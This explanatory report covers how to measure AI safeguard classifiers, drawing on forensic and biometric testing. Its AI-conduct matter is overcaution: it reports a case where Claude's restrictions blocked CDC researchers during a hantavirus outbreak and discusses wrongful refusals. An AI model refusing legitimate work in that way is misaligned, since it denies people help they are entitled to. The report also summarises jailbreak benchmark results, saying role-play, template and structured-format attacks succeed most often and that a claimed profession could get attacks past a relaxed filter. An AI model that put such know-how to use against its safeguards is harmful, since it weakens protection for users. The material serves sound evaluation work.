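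To avoid the dispute, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* that the full table of results be published, showing how often same-source and different-source pairs each led to identification, exclusion and an inconclusive answer. Readers can calculate any of the disputed rates from those six numbers, but they can't reconstruct the table from two error rates. The researchers also distinguish a correct answer, which matches the facts, from an appropriate one, which follows the laboratory's procedure. An inconclusive answer can't be correct or incorrect, but it can be inappropriate if the procedure called for a decision.

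This distinction also helps with dual-use requests. Refusing the vaccine researcher may be appropriate under a developer's policy even though it prevents no harm. An evaluator can measure how well a filter follows its policy without deciding whether the policy is good, as long as nobody presents the result as a judgment of the policy itself.

### Partial answers and safe completions

AI systems also give answers that are neither full compliance nor refusal. A model may explain a general principle but leave out the important steps, or it may open with a refusal and then give instructions. Developers train models to give safe completions, which supply the harmless part of an answer and withhold the dangerous details. In reply to the flu question, a model might explain how scientists update vaccines without listing any mutations.

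Suppose an evaluator sends a system 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 legitimate ones, with these results:

| | Answered in full | Answered in part | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 50 | 150 | 800 |
| Legitimate requests | 940 | 50 | 10 |

A developer could count partial answers to harmful requests as successful blocks and partial answers to legitimate requests as successful responses, which would give it a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. If partial answers count as failures in both cases, the rates are 20% and 6%. A regulator should ask for the full table, as Swofford and colleagues recommend for fingerprints.

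Partial answers are easier to resolve than inconclusive fingerprint results, because an expert can read 150 partial answers and judge whether each contains anything that would help an attacker. The evaluator needs written rules for this judgment, or each reviewer will apply a different standard.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sets out such rules. Each answer gets two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it helps someone carry it out. For nine of the eleven hazard categories, an answer is unsafe if either score is 2. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts. A clear refusal scores 0 on both, but an answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it still scores 2 for enablement.

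MLCommons tested eight open-weight models, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five that it classed as large. The results measure how well the models themselves refuse, without the separate filters that a commercial service might add. The testers started with 264 plain harmful requests, 24 in each category. They chose requests that most systems in an earlier trial had handled safely but at least two had not, so that an attack would have some safe behavior to overcome. They sent each request unaltered, then in versions altered by jailbreaks from published research and other existing sources. The attacks and altered prompts are private. MLCommons ran twelve attacks but left one out of the results because its automated judge could not evaluate it properly.

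Across all eight models and the eleven remaining attacks, the judge classed 11.08% of answers to the plain requests and 18.65% of answers to the altered requests as unsafe.

| Hazard category | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% |
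| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% |

The attacks made the most difference in the categories where models usually refused plain requests. Attacks that used role-play or templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and those that put a request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks and several other kinds of attack each produced unsafe answers between 12% and 15% of the time. The three smaller models gave unsafe answers about 21 percentage points more often under attack. Three large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models recognized the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests, or gave answers that the judge misread.

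The judge is an ensemble of language models. To measure its errors, MLCommons had people label 859 answers. Nine reviewers labeled the same 40 answers, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe, but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. Each remaining answer had one reviewer. Measured against these labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It was the best of the ensembles MLCommons tried, and MLCommons had tuned it to miss few unsafe answers, accepting more false alarms.

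### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. The judge flags two kinds of answers: unsafe ones that it catches and safe ones that it flags by mistake. If the true share of unsafe answers is t, then:

observed rate = t × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − t) × false positive rate

Solving for t gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate − miss rate)

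Both error rates here describe the judge, not the filter under test. A false positive means the judge counted a safe answer as a jailbreak, which makes the filter look worse.

Suppose a judge misses 10% of unsafe answers, wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and flags 20% of test answers overall. The true rate of unsafe answers is (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.10), or 17.6%. The correction matters much more when unsafe answers are rare. If the same judge flags 6% of answers, the true rate is only 1.2%, and about five out of six flags are mistakes. A good filter lets few unsafe answers through, so most of its measured misses may be the judge's errors.

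The formula needs separate error rates for truly unsafe and truly safe answers. Maple and colleagues define theirs that way, so the correction should apply. It gives (0.1865 − 0.379) ÷ (1 − 0.379 − 0.164), or about −42%, for the answers under attack and −59% for the plain requests. A share of answers can't be negative, so the judge's measured error rates cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole.

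The violent crimes category shows the conflict most clearly. Eight models each answered 24 plain requests, and the judge flagged three of the 192 answers (1.56%). A judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe answers would have flagged about 73, even if every answer had been safe.

A likely explanation is that the 859 labeled answers were harder to judge than the typical answer in the benchmark. They came from only 15 requests and a different set of 12 systems. The benchmark may contain many more plain refusals, which a judge can easily recognize. Suppose the judge never flagged plain refusals, which made up 80% of the safe answers, and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the other safe answers. Its overall false positive rate would be 7.6%, and the corrected share of unsafe answers would be 4.6% for plain requests and 14.6% under attack.

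Those figures rest on an invented mix of answers. If the measured miss rate of 16.4% holds, the true share of unsafe answers under attack could be from zero to 22%, depending on the judge's false positive rate. The increase caused by the attacks is also uncertain; in the example it is 10 points, more than the published 7.57. But Maple and colleagues say answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge. If the false positive rate were 7.6% for plain requests and 15% under attack, the true increase would be less than one point. Judge error of that size could not easily explain the much larger increases for the smaller models, so the attacks probably worked on those.

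Maple and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise, but they consider the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to one another. Relative grading works only if the judge makes similar errors on each system. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers 5% of the time, and the judge misses 16.4% of these. One model refuses in a single sentence, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its safe answers. The other writes long safe answers, and the judge wrongly flags 12% of them. Their measured rates would be 6.1% and 15.6%. If the first model were the reference for the grades, it would get "Good" on MLCommons' scale and the second would get "Fair", although they give unsafe answers equally often and the second may be more useful.

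### Choosing and checking a judge

Judges differ a good deal even on the same answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges on two sets of human-labeled answers. Five of them need a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave all five the same one so that differences between them would come from their methods. On a set of 400 answers that included refusals, the best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. JADES breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how fully the answer deals with each one. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second with 89.5%.

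The other set had 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them explicit refusals. People labeled 73 as successful jailbreaks and 257 as failures. Mu's percentages imply the following counts for JADES and for JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict.

| Judge | Successful jailbreaks flagged | Failed jailbreaks flagged | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 | 0 | 22.1% |
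| JADES | 67 | 10 | 23.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench's judge made 48 mistakes, but the success rate based on its verdicts is less than four points too high because its misses and false alarms partly cancel out. A roughly correct success rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge is accurate. The same judge could produce a much less accurate rate on a different set of answers.

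JADES's developers created the set of 400 answers, which may favor their method. But JADES also came first on the other set, whose creators had proposed a rival judge. Both sets are in English and come from older models, so a regulator shouldn't assume the ranking holds for current systems. Mu also counted partly successful jailbreaks as successes, so a judge built to flag only complete answers would lose points.

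The safest course is to have people check a random sample of answers from the test itself. Suppose a judge flags 18.65% of the answers, and reviewers read 300 flagged and 300 unflagged ones. If 180 of the flagged answers and 6 of the unflagged ones prove to be unsafe, the true rate is about 0.1865 × 60% + 0.8135 × 2%, or 12.8%. This calculation doesn't depend on how the judge performed on another set of answers. However, finding a few more or fewer unsafe answers among the unflagged ones would noticeably change the result, because each represents many that nobody read. Reviewers with time to read more should therefore mostly read unflagged answers. At least two people should label each answer independently, and the evaluator should publish how often they disagreed.

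## Error rates broken down by group

Even a correctly measured false positive rate is an average, which can hide a much higher rate for one group. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.1% of legitimate requests overall may refuse 2% of those written in an uncommon dialect. Biometric testers use the term "demographic differential" for a difference in error rates between groups of people at the same threshold. NIST has reported these differentials for face recognition since 2017, but public concern about them grew out of a test of a different technology.

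### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. According to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the most-cited figure from this line of research was that two programs got the sex of black women wrong nearly 35% of the time. The association, a trade group, objects that the programs did not identify individuals, as facial recognition does.

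Grother and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2019 report between gender classifiers, which sort one photograph into a category, and face matchers, which compare two. They recommend that anyone who reports bias name the kind of algorithm. But they treat the audit as a warning, because it showed that a person's group can have a sizeable effect on how face-processing software performs, and that performance differs a good deal between developers.

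The same confusion can easily arise with AI filters. Much of the evidence about dialect comes from filters for offensive language or images, and a filter for questions about weapons may behave differently.

### NIST's 2019 study

For the report, published in December 2019, Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The records included age and sex, but only the mugshot records included race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth instead of race, and they included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

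Each algorithm used one fixed threshold for everybody, as most real systems do.

| | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size of the gap | a factor of 10 to more than 100 | a factor below 3 |
| Race or birthplace, good photographs | highest for West African, East African and East Asian people (immigration files) and for American Indians (mugshots) | highest for Asian people and American Indians, lowest for black people (mugshots) |
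| Birthplace, border photographs | not the focus of the comparison | highest for people born in Africa and the Caribbean |
| Sex | two to five times higher for women | often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | highest for the oldest adults and youngest children | often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

The study did not look for causes, but it offers clues to two. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces in the training data matter. Misses seem to depend more on the photograph. Police take mugshots with equipment designed for all skin tones, while border cameras have to work quickly and often in poor light.

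The same gaps usually appeared in one-to-many searches, but some developers, including Idemia, supplied algorithms in which NIST could detect no false positive gaps. Grother and colleagues also list NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks among the developers with stable false positive rates. A search algorithm can adjust its scores using the whole database, which a one-to-one matcher cannot do.

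The gaps matter most when a false match leads to an accusation. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) mentions the wrongful arrests of three African American men, which news organizations reported in the summer of 2020.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* shows how much each one-to-one algorithm's error rates differ between groups. Its tables from March 2025 divide people by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, which makes 50 groups. For false positives, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons between different people match overall. It then lists the lowest and highest group rates, their ratio and several summary measures. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported results from July 2022, in which the worst group's false match rate ranged from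 about six to over 300 times the geometric mean for all groups, depending on the algorithm. For misses, almost all the ratios were between one and two. The gaps had narrowed since 2019, but the pattern was the same.

### Choosing a measure

Setting a separate threshold for each group can completely hide a gap in error rates. The example filter from the discussion of DET curves gives legitimate prompts an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3. Suppose that prompts in group B's dialect score half a point higher, whether or not they are harmful.

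| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, same threshold (3.09) | 0.1% | 0.48% |
| Miss rate, same threshold | 54% | 34% |
| False positive rate, separate thresholds | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Miss rate, separate thresholds | 54% | 54% |

The company runs one threshold for everyone, so its users would experience the error rates in the first two rows. The last two rows compare miss rates at a fixed false positive rate in each group, which makes the filter look perfectly fair. Grother and colleagues criticize most academic studies of face recognition for using this method.

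Error rates also depend on which comparisons are tested. Strangers of the same age, sex and race look more alike than strangers chosen at random, and a Homeland Security study cited by Grother and colleagues found that pairing people this way raised the false positive rate a hundredfold. The equivalent for an AI filter is to test it on harmless questions close to the forbidden subject, since few filters would block an unrelated question, such as a request for a cake recipe, in any dialect.

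Testers then have to express the gap as a number. If one group's false match rate is 1% and another's is 3%, the gap is two percentage points or a factor of three. Howard and colleagues compared two formulas that make opposite choices. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Swiss institute Idiap, uses the largest differences between groups:

FDR = 1 − (α × false match difference + (1 − α) × miss rate difference)

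The Inequity Rate, from NIST, uses the largest ratios:

IR = (false match ratio)^α × (miss rate ratio)^(1 − α)

The weight α sets how much false matches count. Suppose false match rates run from 0.001% to 0.1%, miss rates run from 0.5% to 1%, and both errors count equally. The first formula gives 0.997 and the second gives about 14, where 1 is perfectly fair on both. The hundredfold gap in false matches barely affects the first result because the rates are so small.

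Ratios have the opposite weakness, because they hide how high the rates are. Refusal rates of 0.001% and 0.01% differ by a factor of ten, but few people in either group would ever be refused. If the rates were 5% and 10%, the ratio would be only two, but the second group would notice refusals every day. A useful report gives each group's actual rate.

With many groups, testers also need a baseline to compare the worst one against. If four groups have a false positive rate of 0.001% and a fifth has 0.1%, the fifth group's rate is 4.8 times the arithmetic mean. It can never exceed five times the arithmetic mean, because it pulls that mean up. It raises the geometric mean less, so its rate is about 40 times the geometric mean. But if any group has no errors, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio is undefined. This would happen often with AI filters, because a group with a true false positive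 rate of 0.1% and 500 test prompts has a 61% chance of showing no errors.

In October 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) published ISO/IEC 19795-10, a standard for testing how biometric error rates differ between groups. Testers must state in advance which groups they will compare, which errors they will measure and what size of gap matters to them. The standard covers differences and ratios between error rates, the worst group's rate compared with the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient, which is better known as a measure of income inequality. It lets regulators and buyers decide what gap is acceptable but sets no limit itself. ISO already lists the standard for revision.

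### Did weak algorithms get too much attention?

An industry group, the International Biometrics + Identity Association, complained that critics and the media covering the 2019 report dwelt on algorithms too poor for anyone to buy, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face-scan report*. The association pointed to five algorithms that were at least 99.9% accurate on good photographs. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, added that some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in error rates between groups, and that most algorithms missed black men less often than white men.

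They were right that the worst algorithms are a poor guide to the best. Grother and colleagues also refused to average across algorithms, comparing it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. But NIST found differentials in the majority of the algorithms it studied, so the problem was not confined to a few bad products. The undetectable gaps were in one-to-many search. Among the one-to-one algorithms in the 2022 results, even the best had an error rate for its worst group that was about six times the geometric mean across groups. A 99.9% accuracy figure does not show which group has the remaining errors.

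Buyers do not always choose from the top of NIST's list. NIST does not test cloud services, and Knott and colleagues found lower accuracy for Asian women when they tested five of them. The best answer to the industry's complaint is to name each product, as NIST usually does and did here in more than 1,200 pages of charts.

### Groups that matter for a text filter

A text filter processes words rather than faces, so the groups that matter are people whose words differ, most obviously by language and dialect but also by topics tied to identity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research from 2018 showing that words for an identity can become false signs of abuse if they appear too often in the abusive examples used for training. A filter might then flag people for describing themselves. Age could also matter if teenagers phrase chemistry homework in ways that look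 suspicious, although this is only a guess.

Occupation is probably the most important grouping for misuse filters, because virologists, toxicologists and security researchers can be as hard to tell from attackers as the vaccine researcher with the flu question. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The article does not give the number of refusals or explain whether a separate classifier or the model itself was responsible. This is a single case, but a serious one, because a delay during an outbreak can do more harm than an ordinary refusal.

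If 200 disease researchers each sent 20 requests a day to a service that handles 10 million a day, and the filter blocked a quarter of the researchers' requests, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Tests of dialect

Older filters for offensive language had clear gaps in error rates between dialects. *Harm Is Behavioural* cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Some of the bias came from the people who labeled the training data, who called fewer of these tweets offensive once they knew the likely dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model's false positive rate was higher for African American English at every threshold except the extremes, so moving the threshold would not have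 closed the gap.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators. They started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and used the language model GPT-5.4 to rewrite each one in five other dialects. They sent every version to three filters at fixed thresholds. The table shows results for two of the filters, NSFW-T (a small open-source classifier) and OpenAI's Moderation API.

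| Dialect | NSFW-T, false positive rate | OpenAI, false positive rate | OpenAI, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 0.21% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 0.09% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 0.21% | 71.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 0.25% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 0.17% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 0.17% | 74.6% |

The effect of dialect on error rates varied by filter and by dialect. NSFW-T wrongly flagged prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as prompts in standard English, but it wrongly flagged those in Jamaican English about half as often. OpenAI's filter rarely flagged harmless prompts in any dialect. It missed 70% of harmful prompts in standard English, perhaps because the test counted as harmful many prompts that OpenAI's policy permits, and it missed somewhat more in most dialects. The third filter, LatentGuard, caught more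 harmful prompts in four of the five dialects than in standard English.

Kim and colleagues checked whether the filters were just reacting to unusual text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until an image-and-text model rated the altered prompts as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so the dialect features probably caused the large gaps.

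The translations are the weak point of the study. No native speakers wrote or checked them, and the researchers do not claim that they represent how any community talks. On the similarity scale used for the typo test, the harmless Chicano English prompts scored 0.61 against their originals, little more than the 0.56 average for two different harmless prompts from the same category. The model behind the scale may handle dialect badly, and a separate check by translating the prompts back found negligible changes. But the largest gap in the table comes from the translations that scored lowest on this scale.

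The study also suggests that adding a small amount of dialect data to the training set may fix the gap. Kim and colleagues retrained a filter of the same type as NSFW-T on standard English alone, and its false positive rates in the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the difference fell below 0.2 points. The training and test prompts came from the same translation process, so real dialect speakers might see less improvement.

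### Tests of language

Most multilingual tests use only harmful prompts, so they measure only misses. *SEALGuard* (2025) sent 80,601 unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages to three existing guardrails, which caught a smaller share of the prompts in the other languages than of those in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on an exercise with human reviewers, which found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by an amount that depended on the type of harm.

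But English isn't always the safest language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five families on the same 315 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, collecting ten answers to each prompt, about 1.9 million in all. English had the highest rate of unsafe answers for 22 configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok. The Grok configurations answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

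These refusals came from the models themselves, not from separate classifiers. The test also had no harmless prompts, so Grok may refuse more of everything in Bengali, which would protect Bengali speakers better but also deny them more harmless requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual safeguard classifier, avoids this problem by reporting wrongful refusals and missed harm separately. It also explains that a classifier can wrongly refuse prompts because it has learned to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger.

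Translation can distort comparisons between languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation they studied, but severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme results. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided translation by building prompts in 13 language settings directly from local regulations. For each rule, it paired an unsafe request with a safe one that differed as little as possible. These prompts read more naturally, but the rules differ between languages, so if a filter makes more errors in Korean than in French, the Korean rules may be harder to apply.

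### Matched prompts

Conversations with an AI system don't come with group labels like those in NIST's photograph files. A developer could use software to infer a user's group from the text, but ISO's biometric standard advises against inferring group from the sample under test. The same slang might cause the software to label a user as a dialect speaker and the filter to flag the message. The users labeled as dialect speakers would then be the ones most likely to be flagged, and the gap in error rates between groups would look larger than it is.

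Matched prompts let testers compare groups without knowing who the users are. The tester writes a request and a second version that differs only in dialect, language or stated profession. If the filter blocks one and allows the other, the difference in wording is the likely cause. For dialects, native speakers should write the second version, and someone else should confirm that the meaning is the same.

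Only pairs with different outcomes provide evidence of a gap. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 pairs of harmless requests, each pair worded once in dialect and once in standard English, and the filter blocks 20 requests only in dialect and five only in standard English. If dialect made no difference, each of those 25 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues used on their filters.

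To compare professions, the tester can send the same question with no introduction, with "I am a hospital pharmacist" and with "I am an accountant". The accountant version is a control, like the typos in the dialect study, because any added sentence might change the score.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier study in which language models portrayed African Americans positively when the prompt mentioned race, but negatively when only dialect implied it. A test that just adds "I am African American" to standard English could therefore miss the bias that speakers of the dialect face.

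Matched prompts also leave out differences in what people ask. The CDC researchers probably had trouble because of their subject, and an accountant who asked the same questions might have been refused too. To measure that burden, an evaluator needs a second test with real questions that people in the profession have asked and outside experts have judged legitimate.

### Thirty thousand prompts per group

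By the rule of 30, measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% takes about 30,000 legitimate prompts for each group, or 300,000 for ten groups. If a native speaker can rewrite and check ten prompts an hour, one dialect would take 3,000 hours.

In Kim and colleagues' results, OpenAI's error rate of 0.21% on 2,400 harmless prompts comes from about five errors, and the rates for the five dialects come from between two and six errors each. With so few errors, the filter's error rate could easily be twice as high for one dialect as for another without the test revealing it.

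Face recognition testers have a great advantage here because they can compare each photograph with many others, so they don't have to write each test case. About 2,450 photographs of different people yield three million pairs, though the pairs are not fully independent. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to the demographic report, lists three million different-person comparisons for each of six groups by race and sex. Even at a false match rate of three in 100,000, that would give about 90 errors per group.

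An evaluator who can see a filter's scores can use fewer prompts by comparing average scores, which the ISO standard also allows for biometric systems. In the earlier example, group B's scores were half a point higher, with a standard deviation of 1. With 200 prompts per group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.1, so a half-point shift would be obvious. In the example, that shift raises the false positive rate nearly fivefold, but the evaluator could not be sure of the same increase in practice because real scores near the threshold may not follow a normal distribution. The evaluator would still know which groups to test with the 30,000 prompts.

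### Equal rates and false professions

A system can have equal error rates across groups and still perform badly. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, point out that a face matcher that declares every pair a match is perfectly fair, since its false match rate is 100% for everyone. Similarly, a filter that refuses every biology question treats all biologists equally. Vemury and Howard suggest discarding any algorithm that another beats on both accuracy and fairness. This cut the candidates in NIST's data from 127 to nine, and choosing among those nine is a matter of judgment.

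Some kinds of equality between groups are also incompatible. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones in each of two languages. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful in the first language and one in 100,000 in the second, about 47% of flags are correct in the first and 0.9% in the second. A reviewer who treats every flag as equally suspicious will be unfair to speakers of the second language, even though the filter's error rates are the same for both.

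For false positives, a limit on the worst group's rate is a better goal than equality, because a developer cannot meet it by refusing more requests from everyone else. The regulator should also look at the worst language for misses, because attackers can choose which language to use. Anyone can have a request translated, which is much easier than changing their face to suit a matcher. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests in nine languages and 40% in a tenth, the average miss rate is 8.5%, but an attacker who finds the tenth language can get 40% of harmful requests past the filter.

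A stated profession is even easier to fake. For example, a filter might refuse 20% of virologists' legitimate questions and miss 10% of attacks. If the developer relaxes it for anyone who claims to be a virologist, it might refuse only 2% of legitimate questions from those users but miss 60% of attacks. A matched test with only harmless prompts would show a large improvement for virologists, but it would not show that attackers could get past the filter more often by adding a sentence claiming to be virologists.

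An evaluator should therefore also run matched professions on harmful requests, and treat any fall in the block rate for those requests as a security flaw. This limits what a filter can do for the CDC researchers based only on what they say about themselves. The developer could instead confirm their employer and give their accounts a looser threshold. The evaluator would then need to test those accounts separately and check how hard it is for an outsider to get one.

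## Testing against people who try to defeat the system

NIST measures false match rates by comparing photographs of different people, none of whom tried to look like anyone else. Testers call such people zero-effort impostors. A false match rate of one in 100,000 means that a stranger who picks up a phone will almost never unlock it with their own face, but the rate doesn't measure how often a thief wearing a mask of the owner would succeed.

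The FIDO Alliance warns in the 2025 edition of its certification rules that the false accept rate gives no information about dedicated attacks. To earn the highest grade of component certificate under those rules, a product has to accept fewer than one in 10,000 zero-effort impostors, but it may accept up to 7% of attempts with any one type of fake, a limit 700 times as high.

For a safeguard classifier, the closest equivalent of a zero-effort impostor is someone who asks for harmful help in plain words. AI systems usually handle those requests better than disguised ones, as the MLCommons results for violent crime suggest. A developer that tests only plain requests therefore learns very little about how its system handles determined users.

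### One error rate for each type of attack

Biometric testers developed a second kind of test to deal with attackers. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), usually called 30107-3, covers presentation attacks, which are deliberate attempts to fool a sensor, for example with a mask, a photograph or a fake finger. The standard divides these attacks into "species". The fakes in a species are all made the same way but copy different people.

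Testers calculate a separate error rate for each type of attack, which is the share of attempts that succeed. To summarize a group of attacks of similar difficulty, they report the rate for the most successful type. Suppose a laboratory tries three types of mask 100 times each, and 1, 1 and 40 attempts succeed. The average success rate is 14%, but an attacker who knows which mask works will get in 40% of the time. The average also depends on how many poor masks the laboratory includes. Seven more types with a 1% success rate would lower it to 4.9%, but the highest rate would still be 40% and the product would be no safer.

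ISO/IEC gives an example in which two systems face ten types of attack. The first stops every attempt of nine types and none of the tenth, which comes to 90% of all attempts. The second stops 85% of the attempts of each type. The standard treats the first system as less secure, because anybody who learns about the tenth type can always get in. The first would be the better choice only if something else, such as a guard, kept people from using that type.

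When many attack types are tested, one may do well by luck, so reporting the worst result can make a product look weaker than it is. FIDO laboratories test 14 types with 150 attempts each, and the 7% limit allows at most ten successes per type. If the attempts were independent, a product that let through 5% of attacks of every type on average would have about an 87% chance of passing on any one type, but only about one chance in seven of passing on all 14. The FIDO Alliance therefore expects vendors to aim well below the limit.

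A low rate of accepted attacks also means little unless genuine users can still get in, since a lock that rejects everyone stops every mask. The 2023 edition of the ISO/IEC standard added a measure that sums the share of attacks accepted and the share of genuine users rejected at the same threshold. A lock that rejects everyone scores 100%, all of it from rejected genuine users. The sum treats both errors as equally bad, so a buyer should also look at each rate separately. For a safeguard classifier, the equivalent of the share of genuine users rejected would be the false positive rate.

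The standard also separates tests of the fake detector from tests of the whole product. The matcher may reject a mask that the detector missed, because the mask doesn't look enough like the owner. Similarly, a model may refuse a harmful request that its filter let through. A regulator needs to know whether a developer's figure is for the filter alone or for the whole system.

### Attack levels

A rate for the worst type of attack makes sense only among attacks of similar difficulty, since some attack will eventually defeat almost any system. The ISO/IEC standard calls an attacker's capability "attack potential", which depends on knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. The FIDO Alliance divides attack potential into three levels.

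| Level | Time | Skill | Equipment | Obtaining the victim's face or print | Types tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to a day | layperson | standard | easy | 6 |
| B | up to a week | proficient | standard or specialized | moderately hard | 8 |
| C | more than a week | one or more experts | specialized or custom-made | difficult | none |

An attack belongs to level B if any one of these factors reaches that level. The framework behind the table has two more factors, knowledge of the product and access to it. The FIDO Alliance leaves them out because an attacker can buy a copy and study it.

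For a FIDO certificate, the laboratory recruits 15 volunteers, makes a fake of each volunteer for each of the 14 types, and tries each of the 210 fakes ten times. At least four of the level B types must be tailored to the product's technology. Fakes of each type may fool the product in at most 15% of attempts for the lower grades and 7% for the higher ones.

iBeta, an American laboratory that works under accreditation overseen by NIST, grades attacks partly by money. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) allows $30 of materials for each type at Level 1 and $300 at Level 2. A product passes Level 1 only if no attack succeeds, and Level 2 if no more than 1% do. Biometric Update's *Suprema’s BioStation 3 gets biometric PAD level 1 conformance stamp from iBeta* adds that testers spend at most eight hours on each Level 1 type, and that volunteers also log in as themselves before and after the attacks.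 In 2025 iBeta introduced a Level 3 for faces, with looser limits on time and money. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article, it represents attackers with substantial funding and background knowledge.

Vendors often attribute these levels to ISO. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* calls this the most repeated mistake in the industry. The standard has no levels and sets no pass mark. iBeta tells clients that they can claim conformance with the standard's methods but not ISO certification.

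### What a pass establishes

A pass is good evidence that one version of a product resisted a particular list of attacks made by one laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the product would resist other attacks of the same level. ISO/IEC estimates that testers could define tens of thousands of types of fake finger from current materials, and warns that error rates measured on some types cannot be applied to new types. A more skilled laboratory might also succeed more often with the same type, and even a slight change to the product's hardware or software could make the old measurements useless.

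Even the listed attacks may sometimes work on a product that passed. A Level 1 test of a whole product consists of 360 attempts, 60 with each type of attack. By the rule of 3, an attack that failed all 60 times could still have a true success rate of 5%. If iBeta applies its Level 2 limit to the total, a product can pass with three successful attacks in 300 attempts. All three could be of one type, which would then have worked in 5% of its attempts.

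Attackers can also try more than once. FIDO laboratories switch off any limit on repeated attempts during testing, but a phone might allow five before it requires a passcode. If a fake works 7% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker with five attempts has about a 30% chance of getting in (1 − 0.93^5).

Vendors can also prepare to some extent. FIDO laboratories give them the recipes for the fakes well in advance. iBeta doesn't let clients choose the attacks, but it allows them to retake the test after a failure. A buyer who sees only the final pass may not know how many attempts it took.

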